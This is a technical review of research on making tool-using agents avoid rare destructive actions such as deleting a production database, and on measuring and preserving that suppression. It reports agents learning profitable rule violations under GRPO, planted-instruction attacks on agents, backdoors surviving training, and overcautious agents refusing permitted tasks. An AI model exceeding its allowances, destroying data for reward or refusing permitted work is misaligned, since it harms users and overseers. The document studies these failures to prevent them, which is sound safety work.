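Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used a teacher that had learned safety during pretraining, from a corpus in which unsafe documents had been rewritten as safer text or refusals. Both teacher and student had 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning it on grade-school arithmetic.

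| Model | Harmful compliance before arithmetic training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Student, off-policy distillation | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% |

The on-policy student kept much more of its safety and averaged 48.2 percent on four general benchmarks, compared with 27.4 percent for the safety-pretrained model. But comparing the on-policy and off-policy versions doesn't isolate the effect of the text's source, because the first used reverse KL and the second used forward KL. The on-policy loss also covered only the student's 16 most likely tokens, so it probably would have left out a one-in-a-million deletion.

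The teacher doesn't always have to be a separate safety-pretrained model. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a copy of the student, which they gave a constitution (a written set of safety principles). They trained models that answer questions about images. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its original version on safety in 64.5 percent of comparisons, but on helpfulness in only 25 percent. The constitution had made the teacher too cautious, so the student learned to give short, formulaic refusals.

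Before distillation, the researchers then fine-tuned the teacher on a mixture of the original model's ordinary answers and safe answers written under the constitution. The resulting student won 77.8 percent of comparisons on safety and 81.3 percent on helpfulness, compared with 59.6 and 56.5 percent for supervised fine-tuning alone. That baseline was trained without the constitution, so the on-policy stage may not explain the whole difference. The distillation also scored only sampled tokens.

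*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair comparison by using the same prompts for both methods. On-policy distillation averaged 4 points higher on safety and 3 points higher on reasoning than fine-tuning on safe answers the model had written in advance. The two methods still used different losses, since only the on-policy method used the teacher's full probabilities.

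The benefit of on-policy text is less clear when researchers control for the loss. Piskorz and colleagues varied the text source and the direction of KL separately on reasoning tasks. The best settings reached 72 percent accuracy with on-policy text and 73 percent with off-policy text. The direction of KL mattered more than the source, and forward KL worked well with either source. They didn't test safety.

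Most of the safety results come from chat and concern harmful requests, which the untrained models often carried out. Two studies of planted instructions tested agents with tools. In one, *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), the student reads a document containing a planted instruction, while the teacher, a copy of the original model, reads the document without the instruction. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 26.7 to 4.7 percent, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 92.8 to 90.7 percent. GRPO lowered attack success further, to 0.7 percent, but completion dropped to 82.5 percent.

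Dhouib and colleagues reduced attack success from 39.5 to 1.0 percent, while ordinary performance fell by one point. Their student learned from trajectories and probabilities saved from its original version instead of generating new rollouts during training, so an agent's own text can be useful even when it is slightly out of date. Neither study included an accidental deletion or an action that was rare before training.

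### When written examples are still necessary

Distillation requires a teacher that is safer than the agent in the situations the agent reaches. For the server with `db_old_copy`, the teacher could be a copy of the agent with an extra instruction to check for open files before deleting a directory. Telling the teacher that `db_old_copy` is the live database would be riskier, because the agent could learn to avoid deleting directories with that name without learning to check.

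The developer should test the instruction before training. Fu and colleagues measured how often an added instruction turned a model's unsafe answer into a safe one. Instructions that did this more often produced safer students in all three models they tested. On the customer's server, the developer can compare deletion rates with and without the instruction. If both rates are 20 percent, the student can't learn from the teacher to avoid this deletion. If the teacher stops deleting anything, the student may become as unhelpful as Wen and colleagues' first model.

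The agent's rollouts also have to reach the dangerous situation, which the developer may not know how to create. If the action stays rare in every situation the developer can build, repair has no failures to correct, and distillation makes the action only slightly rarer.

The smallest addition from outside the agent's policy is then the start of a tool call. The developer can take one of the agent's own rollouts, append `delete_volume(id="` and have the teacher score the next token. Every such example gives the push of 0.01 or 0.07 from the table's second row, instead of one in 10,000 rollouts. The teacher has to remain safe after text it might not have written, and the developer can check this directly from the teacher's probabilities.

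Correcting the agent's own trajectories works only if the dangerous token is fairly likely once the call has begun. If every token that leads to the harm is rare, or no available teacher is safer at that point, the developer has to write out the whole action and choose a loss whose gradient is larger than the action's probability.

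## How can one measure a change in an action that is almost never sampled?

A developer who has trained an agent not to delete databases needs to know whether deletions became rarer. Counting them before and after training would take millions of attempts. Newer methods need far fewer because they read the model's probabilities directly, or make deletions common and then correct the estimate to account for that. Researchers have tested these methods on text and short programs but not on tool calls, and most of the methods can miss destructive commands that the developer never thought of.

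### What a clean test shows

If an action has probability p, then n independent attempts all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the action's rate when it never occurs in n runs, which is about 3/n. After 48 runs without the action, the rate could still be about 6 percent. At a true rate of 4 percent, 48 runs would all avoid the action about one time in seven, so an agent with no violations in 48 runs and a few after further training may not have changed. A test with no violations also gives no lower limit above zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

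Suppose training cuts the deletion rate from one in a million to one in ten million. If the developer runs ten million attempts before training and ten million after, the expected number of deletions is ten in the first set and one in the second. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level would detect the fall about 84 percent of the time. This requires 20 million attempts for a single task, and detecting a fall would not establish that it was tenfold.

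Counting works much better where the action is common. On the copy of the customer's server, a tenfold drop in the deletion rate would reduce the expected deletions of `db_old_copy` from about 20 in a hundred attempts to about two. But the rate on ordinary servers may have changed by a different amount.

### Reading the probability of a fixed call

A developer can measure the probability of a specific call without waiting for the agent to make it. In a method called teacher forcing, the developer supplies the text of the call, as in training with a token-level loss, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The sum is the exact log-probability of that call in that context, however rare the call is. A tenfold fall in probability lowers the sum by 2.3.

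Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this measure for harmful answers. They note that it takes a single pass through the model but misses answers that give the same information in different words.

The probability of an agent's call also depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose the agent deletes a production database with a probability of one in ten million after its usual reasoning. In one attempt in a million, it instead writes that the database is an unused copy, and then deletes it with a probability of 0.9. This rare reasoning leads to about nine-tenths of all deletions, but a test that always supplies the usual reasoning would miss it. A test that samples a thousand pieces of reasoning would almost certainly miss it too.

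### One command and its equivalents

An agent can destroy the same data in many ways. The table uses invented numbers to divide the ten deletions expected in ten million uses among four commands. Training penalised only the first command.

| Way to destroy the data | Expected number before | Expected number after |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_volume(id="prod-db")` | 2 | 0.002 |
| `rm -rf` on the database's directory | 4 | 4.6 |
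| `DROP DATABASE` in a database client | 3 | 3.4 |
| Deleting the server along with its disks | 1 | 1.1 |
| Total | 10 | 9.1 |

The risk to the data fell by only 9 percent, although the penalised command became a thousand times rarer. Some of that command's lost probability went to the other commands, which became slightly more common. A developer who measured only the penalised command could mistake this result for a great success.

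A test set of equivalent actions would expose this. The developer lists calls that should have the same effect, runs each on a disposable copy of the server to confirm that it deletes the data, and adds up their probabilities before and after training. The developer should keep some of the calls out of the training data to test whether the agent learned to avoid the outcome or only the penalised strings. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of such calls, because the list is never complete. When the developer samples whole attempts, a grader should check whether the database still exists instead of searching for known commands, so that unlisted methods count too.

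### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling can estimate the total without a list. The developer draws outputs from a less safe model q, called the proposal, and weights each harmful one by its probability under the real model p:

estimated rate = (1/k) Σ (p(y)/q(y)) h(y).

Here k is the number of outputs, and h(y) is 1 if output y is harmful and 0 otherwise. The weight is the same kind of ratio that reduces the influence of foreign examples in training, but here it corrects a measurement.

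Suppose the proposal deletes the database in 10 percent of attempts and the real agent does so once in a million. If every deletion has the same weight, that weight is 0.00001. A thousand attempts with the proposal would give about 100 deletions and an estimate of the real agent's rate with an error of roughly 10 percent. Direct counting would need about 100 million attempts for the same precision.

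Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build the proposal by steering the model. To measure harmful answers, they compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction that separates the two, and weaken it while the model runs. This makes the model refuse less often. They can also mix in the original model's probabilities at each token, which keeps the steered model close to the original. They use a trial run on some of the requests to choose the settings that should give the smallest error.

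In tests on 313 harmful requests and five open models, the estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure rates around one in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights, a reliable judge of harm and a proposal that can produce every harmful output the real model can. The tests covered single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

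Angell and colleagues suggest extending the method to conversations with several turns. For an agent, the tool outputs would cancel out of the weight, since a server responds to a command the same way whichever model sent it. But the weight would still include the product of the ratios for hundreds of the agent's own tokens, which could make the estimate erratic.

### Estimating the change itself

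Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, come closest to measuring the effect of training. Their method runs the training's effect backwards. For each next token, it computes

log p_α = log p_before + α (log p_before − log p_after) + constant.

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the original. Positive values go beyond the original, towards more failures. The method then has three steps:

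1. Sample outputs at many values of α, without judging them, to find one where failures should be common but not yet dominant.
2. Judge about a thousand new outputs at that value and count the failures.
3. Compute how quickly each failure's log-probability changes with α. The average is the slope of the log failure rate, which gives a straight line back to 0 and −1.

In one example, Qwen3-8B learned to compare secret tokens in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. Two thousand samples typically contained no failures before or after training. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed. For 37 of 41 test rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count.

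The fall in the failure rate caused by training may be easier to estimate than the rate before or after training. If the line is straight, the failure rate falls by a factor of e^slope between 0 and −1. An error of 0.2 in the slope changes that factor by only about 22 percent, but over the 5.5 steps from 4.5 to −1, the same error changes the estimated rate at −1 threefold.

The method requires the token probabilities of both versions, and it can fail on the kind of change shown in the table. Reversing that training would make `delete_volume` common and the other commands slightly rarer. Nearly every sampled deletion would then use `delete_volume`, so the line would show a thousandfold fall.

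Reichherzer and colleagues found a related problem in longer programs, which can fail in several ways. In one task, the amplified samples contained none of the failing programs that the trained model actually wrote. Importance sampling from that batch gave an estimate of about 1 percent of the true rate. The straight-line estimate was only 31 percent too high, but it would also be wrong if training affected the sampled failures differently from the missing ones.

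### Rarer events and changing definitions

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, cite the deletion of a production database as an example of why very rare events need measuring. They train the proposal instead of steering it, and limit how far it moves from the original model to keep the importance weights stable. They checked the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest, which were appearances of particular tokens in the output, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the compute used for training.

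The models were GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma, and the events concerned only text. Training the proposal also requires a score that rises as the output gets closer to the event. Deleting a database through tool calls is a yes-or-no outcome, so a developer would have to invent such a score.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They pause many half-written outputs, group them by signals inside the model, copy those in rare groups and drop some from common ones. They adjust each output's weight to compensate, so the estimate is correct on average however the outputs are grouped. If the developer later thinks of another destructive command, they can use the same samples to estimate how often it occurs. The tests covered harmful text, such as toxic stories.

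### Forecasting from the worst contexts

All these estimates apply only to the contexts the developer tests, and small differences in context can change them greatly. When Angell and colleagues reworded one harmful request to Phi-4 without trying to attack the model, the estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Ten thousand direct samples could not confirm the lower figure, but the gap is too large to ignore.

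Jones and colleagues forecast the highest chance that any single request will produce the bad behaviour when a model receives many more requests than the developer tested. They measure this chance, the elicitation probability p, for each tested request and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extend the line to make the forecast.

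Suppose the worst server in 100 has a deletion probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. On the fitted line, the log of this probability moves a third of the way to zero with each tenfold increase in servers. The worst server in 100,000 would have a deletion probability of about 1.7 percent.

When forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the true worst case in 86 percent of tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. That accuracy is useful for spotting danger before release, but a tenfold error could hide a tenfold improvement. The method also assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues also tested "misaligned actions", but these were answers to multiple-choice questions.

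### Using the model's internals, or none of them

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often random inputs make a chosen token the model's top prediction. One method needs no example of the rare output. It records the model's last internal vector for each of n inputs, splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. If the parts are independent, this gives n² artificial samples, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion.

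Wu and Hilton tested this method on models with one to four layers and events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling over inputs. They say the behaviours people really worry about probably involve long outputs or actions in the outside world, which they did not study.

RARETRAP, described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. It generates 1,000 random prompts with the help of a second model and scores how severe each reply is. It then keeps the tenth of prompts with the most severe replies, creates variations that remain at least as severe, and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, 23.3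 percent of the prompts left after three rounds produced replies of at least 6,000 tokens, which gave an estimated probability of 0.000233 for replies of that length.

Each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 replies. Changing the second model shifted some results by up to two orders of magnitude, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They tested only overlong and repetitive text, both of which vary by degree. Measuring deletions this way would again require inventing a severity score.

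| Method | Access needed | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed call | Token probabilities | One harmful sentence per topic |
| Angell and colleagues | Weights | Single chat replies |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities before and after training | Short Python programs |
| Jones and colleagues | Token probabilities or repeated samples | Chat replies and multiple-choice answers |
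| Wu and Hilton | Weights | Single tokens |
| RARETRAP | Replies only | Overlong and repetitive replies |

### The same call, permitted and forbidden

Even an accurately measured fall in the total may only mean that the agent has stopped deleting anything. To check this, the developer can measure the probability of one call, `delete_directory(path="/srv/db_old_copy")`, in two matched contexts. These probabilities are invented.

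| Context | Before training | After, if the agent learned to check | After, if it learned to avoid the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live database uses the directory | 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Nothing uses it, a tested backup exists and the user named it | 90% | 88% | 1% |

A test with only the first context can't tell the two outcomes apart.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this principle. Each task has four versions that share tools and workflow but differ in how risky the task looks and whether the agent may do it. Judges examine the tool calls and the final state of the simulated environment. Across 1,000 sets of tasks, GPT-5.5 was safe on 99.5 percent of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7 percent of the permitted tasks that looked risky. On the same measures, Qwen3.8-27B scored 97.4 and 37.1 percent, while a version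 with its safeguards removed scored 66.4 and 90.2 percent. This suggests current safety training mostly makes agents more cautious in general.

The forbidden tasks in *AgentBoundary* are disguised harmful requests, so they don't cover accidents during permitted work. The benchmark is also too small to measure rare actions, since even a perfect score on 1,000 tasks would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent. A developer could use its design and compute the probability that the agent assigns to each equivalent call in both the permitted and the forbidden context.

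## Does the suppression survive later reinforcement learning?

After training an agent not to delete databases, developers usually train it further on coding or office tasks with on-policy reinforcement learning. If the suppression worked, the agent no longer samples the deletion, so this later training doesn't maintain the suppression or reveal that it has weakened. The evidence on how long suppression lasts is mixed, and no published experiment appears to test this exact sequence.

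### How suppression can wear off

Suppose later training uses servers like the customer's, where the cache is empty and `db_old_copy` holds a live database. The grader checks only whether enough space was freed, so deleting the database scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Even with this strong incentive to delete, the expected gradient on the deletion's logit is still the deletion's advantage multiplied by its probability. The table assumes exact gradients, a step size of 1 on the logits, and the same relative probabilities among the other actions as in the disk-space example.

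| Deletion's probability when later training starts | Expected deletions in 100,000 rollouts | Updates before reward alone makes it common |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.0001 | About 600 million |
| One in a million | 0.1 | About 600,000 |
| One in a thousand | 100 | About 600 |

Deep suppression therefore protects well against reward alone. The larger danger is that something else makes the deletion more likely first. Later training changes weights that all the agent's actions share, so rewarding routine deletions could also raise the catastrophic deletion's logit. A rise of 6.9 relative to the other logits would make that deletion about a thousand times more likely.

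Once the deletion reappears in a rollout, reinforcement learning can quickly make it more likely. If one rollout in a group of eight deletes the database and the other seven try to clean the empty cache, GRPO gives the deletion an advantage of +2.65. One update of step size 1 then nearly doubles its probability.

Later reinforcement learning can also weaken the safe alternative. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) notes that negative feedback can suppress valid reasoning steps just because they occur in failed attempts. Suppose the agent learned to call `list_open_files` before deleting a directory. If it checks, finds nothing it can safely remove and scores 0, GRPO may make the check less likely. Without the check, the agent may no longer recognise the situation in which it learned not to delete.

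There is also a reason to expect suppression to last. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compared agents before and after adding GRPO to supervised fine-tuning. Success on a single attempt rose by 1.2 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on model size, but the chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts rose by only 0 to 2.3 points. This suggests that GRPO mostly made the agents more consistent at things they could already do. If so, a suppressed action would tend to remain suppressed.

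The same paper's method resamples tool calls when every attempt that used a tool has failed, and raised the four-attempt rate by another 1.8 to 2.8 points. A developer who adds this kind of exploration to find missing good actions may also bring back suppressed bad ones.

### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

The most encouraging result for agents comes from *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026). Plaut ran 27 language models on the 144 tasks in ToolEmu, which uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. In one task, the user asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible, and the agent has to infer that it should not delete important files.

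Two evaluator models scored all 3,888 trajectories for safety and, separately, for helpfulness, on scales from 0 to 3. Plaut trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO on pairs of these trajectories. Plaut trained each model on half of the tasks, first for safety and then for helpfulness, and tested it on the other half using the evaluator that had not supplied its training scores.

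The measure of persistence compares three versions of a model:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone).

If a model scored 1.4 on safety after helpfulness training alone, 2.6 after safety training alone, and 2.4 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, then 1.0 of the 1.2-point safety gain would have persisted, or 83 percent. The actual average was 84 percent, with individual results from 64 to 105 percent. When Plaut reversed the order, only 4 to 11 percent of the helpfulness gain survived the safety training, on average.

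This is good evidence that safe behaviour during legitimate requests can survive some kinds of further training. But both stages used fixed trajectories, so a suppressed action could not reappear in the agent's own attempts and earn a reward. The pressure to act unsafely may also have been weak, because helpfulness and safety were almost uncorrelated across the trajectories (R² = 0.01). Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

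Fixed data made the test harder than on-policy training in one respect, because a pair can raise the probability of an unsafe trajectory even if the agent would no longer sample it. The unsafe behaviour was common at the start, since the open models usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. The result may therefore not apply to an action that was always very rare.

### Tasks where breaking a rule pays

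In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) studied much stronger pressure. In one type of task, the agent completes jobs using its own computation and requests to an outside service. The instructions set an allowance for these requests, but nothing enforces it, and exceeding it lets the agent finish more work. The agent can complete the task within the rules, but some attempts that break them, which Shen calls profitable violations, earn more reward than any compliant attempt could.

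Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B on such tasks with GRPO. On nine service tasks, the original model broke no rules in four attempts at each, but after training it committed profitable violations in 32 of 36 attempts. The original model's clean attempts are weak evidence that it never broke the rules. Even with all 36 pooled, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 8 percent on its violation rate, and that limit is too low because the nine tasks were selected for having no violations.

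Violations also spread when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded them. After 128 updates, the model committed profitable violations in 97.9 percent of attempts at new service tasks with a restricted allowance. Genuine work on tasks with a larger allowance reached its maximum, so a developer tracking only performance would have seen an improvement.

That run used 2,048 rollouts, about 512 of them on tasks that rewarded violations. An action with a probability of one in a million would have had about a 0.05 percent chance of appearing in those 512, so the violations that took over must have been far more common than that at the start. Shen did not suppress them offline beforehand, so the experiment shows how strong the pressure can be but doesn't test whether suppression would withstand it.

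### Reinforcement learning on models that are already safe

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, come closest to testing whether on-policy training erodes the suppression. They compared Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, using five sets of harmful prompts. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points. In two models that other groups had trained with supervised fine-tuning, the share was about 25 points higher than in the model they started from.

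The average makes reinforcement learning look safer than it was for the best-behaved model. Some of the tests started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 62.6 percent of the prompts in BeaverTails, the largest test set. This model had little safety to lose, and it gave fewer harmful answers after training. The table shows results on the same 1,000 prompts for models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

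| Further training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9% |
| GRPO on mathematics | 15.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, OpenThinker | 27.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, s1.1 | 50.3% |

The rise from 9.9 to 15.7 percent is too large to be sampling noise on this set, although the rate changed little on the four smaller sets. On-policy training can therefore erode safety, though it seems to do so more slowly than supervised fine-tuning. This comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned models learned from different data. The tests also covered harmful requests in chat, while the training reward was for correct mathematics and had no connection with harm. In contrast, when an agent frees disk space by deleting a database, the harmful action earns the reward.

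### Why some safe behaviour fades faster

Many studies have found that fine-tuning weakens a chatbot's safety, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that this can happen even with harmless data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretraining behaviour. It also cites an experiment in which backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a trigger, survived supervised, reinforcement and adversarial training. Training can therefore leave a behaviour intact when it never includes the context that produces it, which could help suppression last in rare situations.

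The wording of the safe response also seems to matter. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to answer harmful requests with a stock refusal. The model learned the refusal almost perfectly within about 100 steps, as fast as it learned to answer with an unrelated sentence. The refusal also produced a gradient about eight times as large as natural, request-specific responses did, which suggests that the model had to change more to learn the refusal.

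The NEST method replaces stock refusals with responses that explain why the particular request is harmful. The researchers generated these responses with an instruction-tuned version of the same model, after weakening its tendency to refuse. They then took one model trained on stock refusals and one trained with NEST, and fine-tuned both on 7,473 arithmetic problems. NEST preserved more of the refusals, but its refusal rate on 520 harmful requests still fell by about half, from 67.7 to 34.2 percent, compared with a fall from 60.6 to 16.2 percent for stock refusals.

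In a DPO experiment with Alpaca-7B, Zhang and colleagues varied only which safe response served as the chosen one. The model wrote 50 candidates for each prompt, and they selected from those that a separate model had judged safe.

| Chosen response | Harmful answers after DPO | After further fine-tuning on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Most natural to the model | 14.8% | 58.6% |
| Random | 11.9% | 61.0% |
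| Least natural to the model | 12.9% | 65.8% |

The least natural responses did better than the most natural ones at first and worse later, so a developer can't choose training examples by their immediate effect alone. The seven-point difference is small compared with the loss in every version. Longer or more varied responses may also explain part of NEST's advantage, since the experiments did not separate length and variety from naturalness. The later training was supervised, and the researchers did not test tool use or GRPO.

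For an agent, these results support writing the chosen response in the agent's own words, such as a normal call to `list_open_files`, rather than using a stock refusal from another model. Safety also persisted more in Shang and colleagues' on-policy student, which weakly supports the same choice.

Neither study tested rejected examples written by another model. If the agent learned mainly to avoid that model's wording, the original training may have only slightly lowered the probability of a deletion in the agent's own wording. A developer who later sees the agent delete a database could wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning had eroded the suppression. Measuring the probability of deletions in the agent's own wording before the later training starts would distinguish erosion from suppression that was weak from the start.

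### Keeping a penalty in the later reward

The simplest remedy is to keep penalising the deletion in every later stage. Shen subtracted 1 from the score of any attempt that broke a rule. On 32 new tasks in which requirements changed partway through, the model trained with this penalty completed 89.1 percent of attempts safely, compared with 53.1 percent for the model trained without it and 67.2 percent for the original model. All three did the full amount of work. On a harder set that combined several changing rules, the penalty raised safe completion only from 45.3 to 56.3 percent.

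The penalty must exceed the extra reward that a violation gets. On the server with the empty cache, deleting the database scores 1 and the alternatives score 0. If the penalty is 0.5, the deletion still scores highest, and GRPO's normalisation gives it the same advantage as with no penalty, +2.65 in a group of eight. A penalty of 1 produces a tie and no gradient. A penalty of 2 changes the advantage to −2.65, so training on the same rollout makes the deletion less likely.

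As with RLVP, the penalty acts only on violations that the agent samples, so it has no effect while the suppression holds. If the deletion reappears, the penalty prevents the task reward from reinforcing it. Adding the penalty late works less well. When Shen continued training a model that had already learned to exceed its allowance, the model committed violations in 44 of 48 attempts without the penalty and 34 of 48 with it.

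*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) trained agents to try standard tools before riskier ones, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Both stages encouraged this behaviour, so the result does not show how long the effect of fine-tuning would have lasted if reinforcement learning had not supported it.

### Staying close to the suppressed model

A KL penalty can discourage the agent from moving away from the suppressed model, but at its usual strength it barely limits an action that earns more reward. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, where r is the reward and β is the penalty's strength, as in the derivation of DPO. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model, so if a deletion earns one point more than the alternatives, its odds grow by a factor of exp(1000). Suppressing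 the deletion to one in a billion would make no difference to that final policy, although training might take a very long time to reach it. To keep a deletion that starts at one in a billion below one in a million, β would have to be at least about 0.145, which would also slow the learning of useful behaviour.

The proof that reinforcement learning preserves safety assumes that success and safety are statistically independent, which is false when deleting the database earns the reward. The KL penalty also usually limits policy drift only in situations that occur in the later rollouts, and some developers leave it out. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), for example, describes a GRPO recipe for safety training with no KL penalty.

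After training SaFeR-ToolKit on preference pairs with DPO, Xu and colleagues continued with GRPO. They used the DPO-trained model as the reference for the KL penalty and made the reward depend on a safety score. This combination is sensible for an agent too, but their experiment does not show how much of the earlier training would have survived without either safeguard.

### Replaying the old examples

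The developer can also mix the original preference pairs into later training. DPO gives a pair more weight when its margin shrinks, so if later training reduces the margin from 6 to 1, the weight rises from 0.0025 to 0.27 and the pair starts to restore the suppression. The developer has to keep using the model from before the suppression as the reference. If the suppressed model became the new reference, every margin would start at zero and the pairs would lower the deletion's probability further.

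In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared several methods from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without losing old skills. They gave LLaMA2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 arithmetic problems. They averaged attack success over three sets of harmful prompts.

| Method | What it preserves | Successful attacks | Arithmetic problems solved |
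|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| EWC | Weights that mattered most for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| LwF | Internal representations of the new task's data | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | Low loss on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| DER | Logits on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0% |

Limiting changes to important weights (EWC) worked poorly, while both methods that stored old examples nearly eliminated the erosion. A-GEM removes the part of each update that would increase the loss on those examples. DER trains the model to reproduce the logits it had on them before the new task. Both methods stored only 250 examples. In a harder test, where 10 percent of the new data was harmful, storing only 50 examples raised the rate of successful attacks on the DER-trained model from 2.3 to just 3.5 percent.

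Replay made the model more cautious. In that harder test, DER refused 14.4 percent of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0 percent with LwF. An agent would therefore also need stored examples in which deleting a directory is correct.

DER has a further advantage for very rare actions, because it compares logits instead of probabilities. Suppose later training raises the logit of a suppressed token by 7, which raises its probability from one in a billion to about one in a million. The gradient of the squared error with respect to that logit is 14, before any weighting, while the gradient of forward KL would be about 0.000001. If the software averages the squared error over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the 14 falls to 0.00014, which is still about 140 times the forward KL gradient.

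To use this for the full-disk agent, the developer could store contexts that end just before the dangerous argument, together with the suppressed model's logits for the next token. Alssum and colleagues tested only chat models and supervised fine-tuning, so we don't know how well replay works alongside GRPO.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with an agent that deletes `db_old_copy` in about 20 percent of attempts on copies of the customer's server. Researchers would suppress the deletion offline in two versions of the agent, using another model's trajectories for one and minimal edits of the agent's own trajectories for the other. They would then confirm that, in both versions, the probability of deletion in the agent's own words had fallen to, say, one in a million.

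Each version would then go through the same on-policy training under three graders. The first would score tasks where deleting a database never helps, which would isolate drift in the shared weights. The second would reward freed space even when the agent destroyed a live database. The third would subtract more for that destruction than the freed space could add. Further runs would add replay and a KL penalty separately to show which one helped.

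The experiment also needs a comparison action that was always about as rare as the suppressed deletion and never received a penalty. If both actions become more common to the same degree, general drift is enough to explain the change. If the deletion returns faster, the offline training probably left the original tendency partly intact.

During later reinforcement learning, researchers should compute the probabilities of held-out destructive calls every few updates, in both forbidden and permitted contexts. If they waited for deletions to appear in the rollouts, they would discover a failure only after the reward had begun to reinforce it. They should also sample fresh reasoning at each check, because later training could teach the agent a new plan that leads to a destructive call, even if the call stays suppressed after the old reasoning.
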